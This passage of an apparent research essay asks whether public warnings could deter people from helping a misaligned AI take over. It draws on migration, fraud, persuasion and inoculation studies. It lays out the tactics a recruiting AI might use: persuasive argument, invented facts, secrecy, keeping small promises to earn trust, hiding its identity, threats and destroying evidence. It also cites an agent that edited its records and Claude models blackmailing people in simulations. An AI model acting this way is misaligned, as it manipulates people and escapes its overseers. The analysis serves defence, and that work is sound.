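| No session | 40.7% | 38.6% | 25.6% | 1.56% |
| Dangers of the journey | +9.9 points | −5.0 | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| Work and asylum in Europe | +5.8 | −8.3 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
| Both | +11.1 | −10.7 | −4.4 | 0.0 |

Each of the three sessions changed students' beliefs and reduced their wish to migrate by about a fifth. But only students who heard about the dangers alone were less likely to leave. About half as many left, roughly 14 of 1,800 instead of 28, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Students who heard about both the dangers and the job prospects left as often as those who heard nothing. Battiston and colleagues think the economic material may have weakened the message about danger. The drop in the danger-only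 group could also be partly luck.

The session about work and asylum is the closest to a warning about an AI's promises, because students heard that the reward would probably disappoint them. They believed this, but it made no difference to how many left. Battiston and colleagues suggest that students may still have thought their prospects were worse at home. The danger session resembles a warning that the technician could be caught or killed while helping. If the difference between the sessions is real, a campaign might deter more people by describing what could happen to a recruit this week than by disputing the reward promised years later.

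### From changed beliefs to changed behavior

Across these studies, warnings change what people say they believe more reliably than what they do. A brief lesson can raise people's estimate of the risk by 10 to 25 percentage points and cut their stated interest by a fifth to two fifths. These effects fade within weeks or months unless someone repeats the message, though the Gambian video still had some influence on intentions after a year and a half. Effects on behavior are mostly smaller or uncertain. Recipients of the Sunbird letters appeared to change their behavior more, but there was no comparison group.

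Part of the gap arises because most people who hear the warning would not have left anyway. In Guinea, a quarter of students who received no session wished to migrate and about one in six planned to, but fewer than one in sixty left within a year. A campaign can therefore change hundreds of people's minds without dissuading the few who would have left. A warning about AI could likewise persuade many people and still not deter the few who would have helped a misaligned AI.

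The trials also suggest that the worked example for the technician overstated the warning's effect. It assumed that a warning cut the technician's belief in the reward from 40% to 10%, well below the 22% at which helping stopped being worthwhile. The table shows what would happen if the technician's belief fell by the same proportion as trial participants' hopes of a good outcome.

| Measured change in average belief | Equivalent fall for a technician starting at 40% |
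|---|---|
| Chance of not losing money in a fraud, just after the text lesson: 71% to 44% | to 25% |
| The same belief three months after a reminder: 74% to 69% | to 38% |
| Chance of finding a job in Europe, a month after the session on work: 39% to 30% | to 31% |

In each case this technician would still connect the cable. A warning of that strength could deter recruits who were already close to refusing. Some people may also change their minds much more than the average, although in Guinea beliefs about risk shifted fairly evenly across the group. Nobody has measured how much recruits would trust an AI's promise before any warning, so a smaller change might be enough to deter them.

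### What a recruit would have to give up

A fraud victim who listens to a warning keeps their own money. The fraud results are therefore a better guide to how people respond when listening benefits them immediately than to how they respond when it means giving up a prize. The technician has not paid the AI anything, so listening to the warning saves them only the effort and the risk of punishment. Someone who has already done several favors for an AI is more like the victims who kept paying.

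Police can also give a fraud victim a stronger warning than anyone can defensibly give a recruit. Suppose the $279 fee in the trial by Scheibe and colleagues had bought a chance at a $10,000 grant. Judged only by average winnings, the fee would be worth paying if the chance were above 2.8%, so someone whose confidence fell from 40% to 25% should still pay. People who refused had probably stopped seeing the offer as a gamble and realized there was no grant. The defensible warning about AI doesn't rule out a reward, so a recruit can believe all of it and still think the chance is worth taking.

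A fraud victim who stops paying is usually better off straight away, but a technician who refuses to help the AI may still end up living under its control. Technicians are harder to deter the more certain they are that the AI will win.

Migrants are the better comparison in this respect, because a student who stays in Conakry gives up the hope of Europe and still faces poor prospects at home. But most technicians can keep earning a salary legally, and a migrant harms nobody by leaving, unlike someone who helps a misaligned AI. Both differences should make the AI's offer easier to refuse than the journey to Europe.

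## How the AI could answer the warning

In the migration trials, no opponent was ready to rebut the films and statistics, but an AI could rebut this warning. It may talk to the technician every night, while the campaign may reach them only once. If the technician says that AIs don't reward their helpers, the AI can answer within a second and keep arguing. It could also keep a few small promises to build trust, hide its identity, or offer something the warning doesn't cover. The technician could report any of these responses.

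### Arguing back

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

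| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more and replying faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

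*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, casts some doubt on the importance of how much the AI says. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by a third, but did not make it detectably less persuasive. It became clearly less persuasive only when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. However, Hackenburg and colleagues made a much larger cut in the number of claims, from about 37 to 12.

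If evidence matters that much, the AI has a weak case that it would reward its helpers, because no AI has ever won and then done so. It could invent facts, or argue about something else, such as how likely it is to win. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models allowed to lie could argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. A later correction reversed the effect, so a technician who talked to a colleague before acting might stop believing a false argument. The AI could make that conversation less likely by asking for secrecy and an immediate answer.

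AI persuasion can also change what people do, at least when little is at stake. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Participants stood to lose only the bonus, whereas people who help a misaligned AI might risk prison.

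The effects on opinion also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be a problem if the AI needed a helper to keep a secret for a year, but the technician only needs to stay persuaded long enough to connect a cable.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.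 Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. An AI would likewise struggle to persuade the technician by dropping hints for two months. It would have to raise the subject openly, and the technician could close the window. But someone who hopes for a fortune has a reason to keep reading that few people have when the subject is economic policy, so the finding is most reassuring about people who were not already tempted.

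Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that impressive laboratory results have not turned into visible persuasion in the real world. Linch (2026) reaches a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* and, with moderate uncertainty, places current AI between a median person and a median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Both judge partly by the lack of large effects on the public, but a recruiter can succeed even if almost everyone refuses, as long as one suitable person agrees and nobody raises the alarm.

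Researchers disagree about whether people resist an argument more when they know it comes from an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which a language model argued with every participant, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Boissin and colleagues had found that people were persuaded to a similar degree in both cases. Neither result suggests that knowing they were talking to an AI would make the technician safer.

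### Forewarning people about the AI's motive

People become harder to persuade when they are warned that an AI may be trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom saw a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. The notice explained that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. It reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue made no significant difference.

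In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) distinguished between knowing the AI's identity and knowing its motive. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Average shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
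| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone probably failed because people could already tell that the chatbot was an AI, as at least 98% of each group did. People who also saw its instructions, including an order to conceal its goal, argued back more and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. They did not get significantly angrier or leave sooner. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so a warned technician might well stay in the conversation and give the AI more chances to persuade them.

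Attacks on an AI's credibility have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. It persuaded people less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. ChatGPT was correcting a mistake, so distrust can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

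The worked example shows roughly how much halving an AI's persuasiveness could matter. If the warning has cut the technician's belief in the reward to 10%, and points of attitude are treated as percentage points of belief, a shift of 12.6 points would raise the belief to 22.6%, just enough to make helping worthwhile. Half that shift, 6.3 points, would raise it only to 16.3%, and the technician would refuse. If the warning had cut the belief only to 25%, as the fraud trials suggest it might, the AI would not need to argue.

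These experiments also tested forewarning under favorable conditions. Participants read the notice right before the conversation, and neither they nor the AI stood to gain anything if they believed it. The technician may have seen the warning months ago and would want the warning to be wrong.

### Inoculation and how quickly it fades

Inoculation adds practice to a warning by showing people a weakened version of a manipulative message, along with its refutation, before they see the real one. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more skeptical of news in general.

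*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, that measured how long the protection lasts. In the first, a misleading petition lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement on climate change by about 5 points. Among people who had just read an inoculation text, estimates rose by 7 points despite the petition. The table gives the protection in standard deviations, which are based on how much people normally differ from one another. Researchers usually consider an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

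| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about several techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost more than half of its effect in a month. Repeating it after eight days seemed to help, though the difference between people who saw the repeat and those who didn't was not statistically significant. If forewarning faded at the same rate, a notice that cut an AI's persuasiveness by 48% on the first day would cut it by only about 18% a month later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, gives a slightly more optimistic estimate, that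 the effects last at least a week and can last three months or more with brief reminders.

The reminder's content appears to matter. For the video, a booster that reviewed how to spot manipulation kept the effect at 0.44, while one that only repeated the danger kept it at 0.26, little better than no booster. For the technician, a yearly reminder of why nobody could force the AI to reward its helpers would probably do more good than one saying that misaligned AIs are dangerous.

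An AI that can answer back is harder to resist than a petition or a social media post. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that most evidence on inoculation comes from such static material, so it is unclear how well inoculation works in a live conversation that mixes help with manipulation. It also cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped participants recognize the technique, but made them better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A technician with this training could therefore recognize an AI's flattery and still believe its promise of a reward.

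Anyone writing a public warning also has to guess which arguments the AI will use. The AI can read the finished text, look for objections it does not cover, and use a different one on each recruit. The argument that nobody could enforce the AI's promise holds up fairly well against this, because the technician has to find an enforcer rather than win a debate. If the AI names one, the technician can ask what that enforcer could do to an AI that controlled everything.

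### Keeping small promises

An AI can also try to earn trust by doing what it said it would do. How much this should change the technician's mind depends on how often a dishonest AI would do the same. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is honest, meaning that it would keep every small promise and also pay after winning. A dishonest AI would never pay after winning, but it keeps each small promise with probability k. After n kept promises, the odds that the AI is honest are

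(1/9) × (1/k)ⁿ

If the technician assumes that a dishonest AI would cheat half the time (k = 0.5), ten kept promises raise their belief from 10% to 99%. If they realize that a dishonest AI would pay almost every time while it still needed their help (k = 0.98), the belief rises only to 12%. Ten kept promises would raise it above the 22% threshold if k is below about 0.91.

The warning can help a great deal here if people hear it before the AI starts paying them. A campaign can tell them to expect an AI to keep small promises even if it means to cheat them later. This raises their estimate of k, so each payment then fits what the campaign predicted.

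Even with a correct value of k, the technician may find the next request harder to refuse, because they may have come to rely on the income and the AI may have learned what they need and fear.

### Hiding the client or the purpose

The warning is useless to a recruit who doesn't know that the client is an AI. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to debate people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The researchers' anonymous accounts appear to have done better than about 98% of human users. Some claimed to belong to a rape victim or a trauma counselor. Linch considers the study unethical, but thinks that this makes it more like real manipulation.

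An AI that poses as a person can't promise a reward after a takeover, so it has to offer a reward or a story that would be plausible coming from a person. If the technician knows that the job is illegal but thinks a criminal or a foreign government is behind it, warnings about those recruiters may deter them. If they think the job is routine maintenance, only an ordinary check on who ordered the work will help.

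An AI might reveal itself but hide its purpose, for example by telling the technician that connecting the cable is a harmless test. The technician could then believe the warning without seeing that it applies to the request. This works best for tasks that look innocent by themselves, and connecting a rack that the company deliberately keeps isolated does not look innocent.

### Offering something else

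Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. On this view, an AI could persuade people by being unusually good at finding trades that both sides want, without any special power over their minds. To recruit a technician, it would work out what that person lacks and provide it up front. As with any advance payment, the warning could then only raise the price the AI has to pay.

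The AI could also threaten recruits instead of promising them a reward. The warning can weaken only threats that the AI would carry out after winning. But a threat reveals the AI's hostility and gives the recruit a reason to seek protection, so it may be riskier for the AI than a friendly offer.

An AI that appeals to friendship is asking the technician to help for the AI's sake. The warning might still matter to someone who assumes the affection is mutual and would last after the takeover.

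The AI could also try to convince an opportunist that its cause is right. Of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies who initially opposed a policy proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Supporting a takeover is a much bigger step than supporting a change in British policy, and most of the average effect disappeared within months. Still, a warning about broken promises would not answer an argument that the AI deserves to win. Forewarning people about the AI's motive might work better, since it halved persuasion on questions where nobody had promised the participants anything.

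### The risk of being reported

A warning campaign can fail to persuade one person and still persuade others, but one bad approach may end the AI's search for helpers. The earlier estimate, that the AI had just under an 8% chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it, assumed that a single report would end the search. More generally, if a share a of people accept, a share r report the AI, and each report ends the search with probability e, the AI's chance of finding a helper before the search ends is a/(a + re). People who refuse without reporting don't affect this chance, because the AI can ask someone else. If it needs m helpers, its chance of finding them all is (a/(a + re))^m.

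The first row of the table uses the answers from Clymer and colleagues' survey, as before, and the others use invented numbers.

| Accept | Report | Chance that a report ends the search | Chance of finding one helper first | Chance of finding three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 83% | 100% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 7% | 83% | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| 7% | 10% | 100% | 41% | 7% |
| 3.5% | 10% | 100% | 26% | 1.7% |
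| 7% | 30% | 100% | 19% | 0.7% |

If only 10% of people would report the AI, halving the share who accept lowers its chance of finding one helper from 41% to 26%. Tripling the share who report instead lowers it to 19%, even if nobody changes their mind about the reward. A warning could therefore be useful even if it mainly gave people who would have refused anyway a reason to report the AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people supported stronger penalties once they knew a chatbot's purpose, which offers some hope that a warning would increase reporting, though supporting a penalty takes less effort than making a report.

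The risk of being reported also limits what persuasion can achieve. Suppose the AI's arguments double the share of people who agree to help from 7% to 14%, and all of the new helpers would otherwise have kept quiet. Its chance of finding a helper before someone reports it rises from 41% to 58% if 10% of the people it approaches would report it, but only from 8% to 14% if 83% would. The AI might gain more by persuading people who won't help it to keep quiet.

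How much a report harms the AI depends on where the AI is running and who reads the report. Russian handlers kept recruiting in Ukraine despite more than 18,000 reports, because losing a Telegram account did them little harm. An AI on its developer's servers has much more to lose, since one credible report could lead the developer to search its records and shut it down. An AI that had already copied itself to unmonitored machines might lose only an account. An AI could also try to destroy the evidence, as the agent in the AISI incident did when it edited its earlier activity after a public challenge.

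Patience is one of the AI's main advantages over a fixed public message, but it also makes the AI more likely to be exposed. The longer the AI spends winning a recruit's trust, the more time the recruit has to mention it to a spouse, a colleague or the police. Suppose the AI spends 30 days winning the trust of 30 technicians, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling someone on any given day. The chance that at least one of them talks in that time is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%.

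## Side effects, wording and delivery of the warning

A warning that deters some recruits could still do harm in other ways, depending largely on its wording. Developers train AI models on internet text, so a campaign saying that AIs betray their helpers might teach future AIs to do so. It could also discourage useful bargains with AIs, or give people the idea of helping a misaligned AI.

### What AIs might learn from the warning

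Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, raised the worry about training text in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). If the training text mostly describes AIs that deceive people and seize power, a model may learn that AIs behave this way and then do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four small language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of artificial news stories, research papers and science fiction about AIs facing a temptation. The AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in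 those given to the other. Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 short scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one.

| Training text | Scenarios that the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
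| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad AIs had a small effect, and none on unfamiliar scenarios. After further training to be helpful and safe, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The stories of good AIs had a much larger effect, and it lasted. But the models only picked between two written options, and they were far less capable than leading models. Training was too expensive to repeat, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

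OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up with a larger model and 230,000 of the same documents per version. On multiple-choice questions similar to the original ones, the good and bad stories still had opposite effects, but the effects were smaller. In more realistic chats, the two versions usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a version with no extra documents. On tasks the models had to carry out, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

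Anthropic's experience is more worrying. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude models had blackmailed people in simulations because safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations from earlier training, most likely from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that better stories help, though weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem. Turner still calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

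A campaign would add little text to the training data. Ten thousand articles of a thousand words each come to about 13 million tokens, about 1/400 of what Tice and colleagues added to each model's training. A commenter on TurnTrout's post doubted that self-censorship would matter among trillions of tokens, while another urged website owners to keep such text away from the programs that collect training data. Small amounts can matter if developers use them deliberately. Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, but they concentrated those stories in a late stage of training, whereas a campaign's articles would be scattered among the rest of the data.

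The warning needs some extra care because of its subject. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that existing text about superhuman AIs is far more negative than text about today's assistants. A model that came to see itself as superhuman might draw on that negative text, and stories of victorious AIs killing their helpers would add to it.

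Campaigners could reduce the risk by describing the recruit's position instead of the AI's character. The wording "Nobody could make it pay" is about power and gives a model no treacherous AI to imitate. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on documents that flag a claim as false made the models believe it. A vivid story of betrayal might therefore teach mainly the betrayal, even if it is followed by "not all AIs are like this". Developers could also add stories in which an AI keeps its word after it no longer has to. Based on Tice and colleagues' evidence, this would probably do more good than removing the warning.

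### Bargains worth keeping

The warning "Never trust an AI's word" is easy to remember, but it could hinder bargains that make a takeover less likely. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AIs to cooperate, reveal that they are misaligned or do safety research. The plan works only if the AIs prefer a modest payment to a gamble on ruling the world, and expect people to pay.

In its main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, so rebelling is worth about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, and at 60%, about $179 is enough. At 49%, no offer is large enough, because even an offer of unlimited wealth would be worth only 0.49.

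A campaign that taught people to treat every agreement with an AI as worthless could make them less willing to keep their own promises to AIs. An AI that learned of this would have reason to think people were less likely to keep their promises to it, and in a close case, a drop of two percentage points in that probability could be enough for it to reject a deal.

The two kinds of bargain are easy to tell apart, though. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes one in which people hold the money and the power, and can refuse to pay if the AI cheats. If they can't judge the work yet, they can audit part of it, have another AI criticize it, or postpone payment until they can judge it. The technician, by contrast, has to act first and trust the AI afterward. A careful warning would therefore focus on secret offers and on promises that come due once nobody can enforce them. A company that makes deals with AIs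 could also tell its staff who is allowed to make them, so the technician would know that a private message at night was not an authorized offer.

### Giving people the idea

Most people have probably never thought of selling their help to an AI, and they would learn from a warning campaign that it is possible. Some might then volunteer. A volunteer would be especially valuable to a misaligned AI, which would not have to approach thirty strangers, any of whom might report it.

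Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2006), in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, showed how a warning can make bad behavior seem normal. They left marked pieces of petrified wood along paths in an Arizona national park where theft was a problem. When a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, visitors stole about 8% of the pieces. When the sign only asked them not to take any, they stole less than 2%. A campaign that opened with "thousands of people would help an AI take over" could likewise make helping seem normal. It would also encourage each recruit to expect others to help, which makes helping more attractive when success depends on how many people join.

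A misaligned AI would explain the idea of helping it to anyone it approached, so mentioning the idea in a warning reveals little to those people. The extra risk comes from people the AI would never have approached, and this risk grows with the size of the audience. Training for data center staff reaches far fewer such people than a television advertisement does.

Campaigners also have to avoid making the AI sound certain to win, because recruits who expect it to win are harder to deter. The wording "if it won" is better than "when it wins", and explaining how people catch and stop misbehaving AIs would help even more.

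### Money and conscience

Telling people that the AI won't pay its helpers may suggest that helping would be acceptable if it did. A technician who refuses only because the offer seems like a bad deal has no reason to refuse once the AI sends $20,000 in advance. Economists call it crowding out when a financial reason weakens a moral one.

In the best-known experiment, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), six of ten day care centers in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late to collect their children. Late pickups nearly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The fine seems to have turned lateness into a service parents could buy, so they no longer felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting.

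Payment for doing good can have a similar effect. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but 25% did when the question included thousands of dollars a year in compensation. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered people in Gothenburg, Sweden, about $7 to take a health check and become blood donors. The offer of payment lowered the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30% but did not significantly change men's answers.

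Crowding out is far from universal. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that gifts attracted more donors, with more valuable gifts having a larger effect. Some of those donors would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby, but there was no sign that the gifts deterred donors overall. The experiments that did find crowding out often offered small amounts, and the Swiss figures come from a survey.

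None of these studies tested a warning that a bribe is worthless. Laurel Evans and colleagues (2013) came closer in *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour*. Participants read about the benefits of sharing car journeys, and the researchers then watched whether they recycled a sheet of paper. Those who had read only about the environmental benefits recycled more than a comparison group, but those who had read about saving money did not, even if they had also read about the environment. Adding a selfish reason apparently canceled the effect of the unselfish one.

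Recycling paper is very different from refusing a fortune, and the warning is meant for people whose conscience has not already stopped them. But most of the audience would never help an AI, and the campaign needs them to report recruitment attempts. For them, the message should begin with the harm to other people and use the argument about payment only to answer the AI's offer.

### How far to simplify

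A careful message is harder to remember than a blunt one. Researchers debated a similar choice between careful and blunt wording in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay by Nate Soares. Paul Christiano, who had argued that even a slight preference for letting people live could be enough to save them, put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Another commenter feared that selfish readers would take this to mean an even chance of death or a long, pleasant life. They might then prefer a takeover to a long halt in AI development, during which they would probably die of old age. The commenter therefore thought "a misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care" was a reasonable simplification, like those teachers use with children, but later regretted the comparison and denied wanting to lie to adults.

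Christiano objected that the simplified message was wrong, not that it was too alarming. Christiano also thought the exaggeration gained little, because a 50% chance of killing everyone was practically as alarming as a 95% chance. The other commenter found this puzzling, since 95% is nearly twice as much. A third participant said that claims that seem overconfident could hurt the wider movement, because allies may feel obliged to repudiate them in public. The reply was that those allies should simply say they disagree.

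The fear about selfish readers applies more to voters than to recruits. Suppose the AI promises the technician a life worth 120 points, on the scale where life today is worth 100, and treats everyone else well enough to make their lives worth 80 rather than 20. The gap between the technician's life and everyone else's shrinks from 100 points to 40, so the technician has less to gain by helping and would need to be 54% sure of the reward, up from 22%. The danger is that the technician might assume a kind AI is also honest, and so trust its promise more.

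The same dispute arises over whether to use the blunt claim "the AI will betray you" or the more defensible "you cannot know that it will pay, and you cannot make it pay". Suppose people who believe the blunt claim put the chance of a reward at zero, and people who believe the defensible one put it at 10%. Either belief would deter the technician in the main example, but only the first would deter someone who would help for a 3% chance of the reward, perhaps to cure a dying child. If one recruit in five is like that and the rest are like the technician, the blunt claim deters more people only if the number who believe it is more than 80% of the number who would believe the defensible one.

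An exaggerated warning may well deter fewer people than intended. An AI could quote researchers who think some AIs would treat people decently, and a recruit who caught the exaggeration might dismiss the rest of the campaign. The more defensible warning already allows that some AIs might treat people decently. It is also true as far as we know, which matters if the same institutions later want people to believe a promise of protection.

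### Two sample wordings

A poster using the blunt claim might read:

> AI will betray you. When it takes over, it will get rid of the people who helped it. Never trust an AI's word.

A notice for data center staff using the defensible claim might read:

> If an AI asks you to do something in secret, don't do it. Tell security today. Helping could put many people in danger. The AI may promise you a reward later, or threaten you. If it ever got free of human control, nobody could make it keep its promises, however useful you had been. If you have already done it a favor, tell us now. We will protect your job.

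The poster is shorter and easier to remember, but nobody knows whether its claim is true. It also implies that the AI is certain to win and that no bargain with an AI is worth making, and it gives worried readers nothing to do. Fear might make some recruits hope even harder that they will be an exception.

The notice starts with an action and a moral reason, so it still applies if the AI pays in cash. "However useful you had been" is meant for recruits who expect special treatment, and the mention of threats extends the warning to promises of punishment as well as reward. The notice's main weakness is its length. It also mixes a moral reason with a selfish one, a combination that failed in Evans and colleagues' experiment. The last sentence is true only if the employer has made that promise. The AI may also be able to carry out some of the threats right away, so security staff need a plan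 for protecting people.

A campaign could fit the essential part of the warning on a poster that says "If an AI asks you to keep a secret, tell someone." This leaves out the argument about rewards. That may be better for people whom an AI is unlikely to approach, because they can report a strange request without having a view on what would happen after a takeover.

### Who should hear it, when and from whom

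Staff at AI companies and data centers should be warned first, because they control the access that would be most useful to a misaligned AI. There are few enough of them to train in person. The training should also cover contractors, cleaners and guards, since they have physical access too.

An employer is well placed to warn its employees, because only the employer can promise to protect their jobs. It is less convincing on what a victorious AI would do, particularly if it sells AI, so outside researchers could explain that part.

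Officials who control weapons, power grids or police forces need a more detailed warning. An AI might offer them political office or victory over a rival rather than money, and they may be used to making deals with people they don't trust. Security services already brief such officials about foreign recruiters and could add AI to the briefing. Its examples should show why a politician's usual leverage, such as votes or a threat to change sides, would disappear after a takeover.

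For the general public, a line or two in existing advice on fraud and suspicious job offers would probably be enough for now. It would take little effort and reach some of the people AIs hire for errands, without making recruitment by AIs look common. If a real case became public, a wider campaign could use it as an example, and people would be more attentive.

People should get the first lesson before they have access to sensitive equipment, and reminders every few months because the effects of such lessons fade. A notice on the isolated rack could read, "Has a person you know approved this connection?" The technician would see it just before plugging in the cable, when they remember the AI's argument clearly but may have largely forgotten the training.

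Employers could also occasionally send staff fake offers, as many already do with phishing emails. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that an AI approached by outsiders might suspect a test, and a human recruit might too. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 30% chance that the offer is a test, in which case accepting it would bring no reward and the original 20-point punishment immediately. The belief needed to make helping worthwhile then rises from 22% to just under 40%, so the tests alone would almost deter a technician who had never heard the warning. Employers could also use the tests to compare wordings of the warning by how staff behave months later. But punishing small mistakes harshly might teach staff to hide real approaches.

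### Rewards, penalties and amnesty

Besides warning the technician that the AI cannot guarantee its promises, an employer or a government can offer a guaranteed reward of its own. If a company promises $10,000 for a genuine report, it can pay within days, and the technician can sue if it doesn't. The AI could pay the same amount in advance, but it cannot guarantee anything it promises to deliver after its victory.

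For someone with $10,000, a reward of that size doubles their wealth, which is worth about 10 points on the scale used earlier. Because the technician now has to weigh helping the AI against reporting it, helping is worthwhile only if they think the chance that the AI would reward them is at least 38%, up from 22%. A weak warning that lowered their estimate from 40% to only 25% would therefore fail by itself but deter them when combined with the reward for reporting.

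Rewards seem to encourage people to come forward with information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees exposed 41% of large American frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

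Money can also weaken the sense of duty that makes people report. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical wrongdoing. They concluded that rewards may be unnecessary or even harmful when people find the conduct morally outrageous, and matter more otherwise. Either could apply to reporting an AI, depending on whether the technician sees an attempted takeover or just an odd request. A company might therefore put the duty to report first and present the payment as thanks. It would also need to check the records before paying, because an employee could easily prompt an AI into making a suspicious offer.

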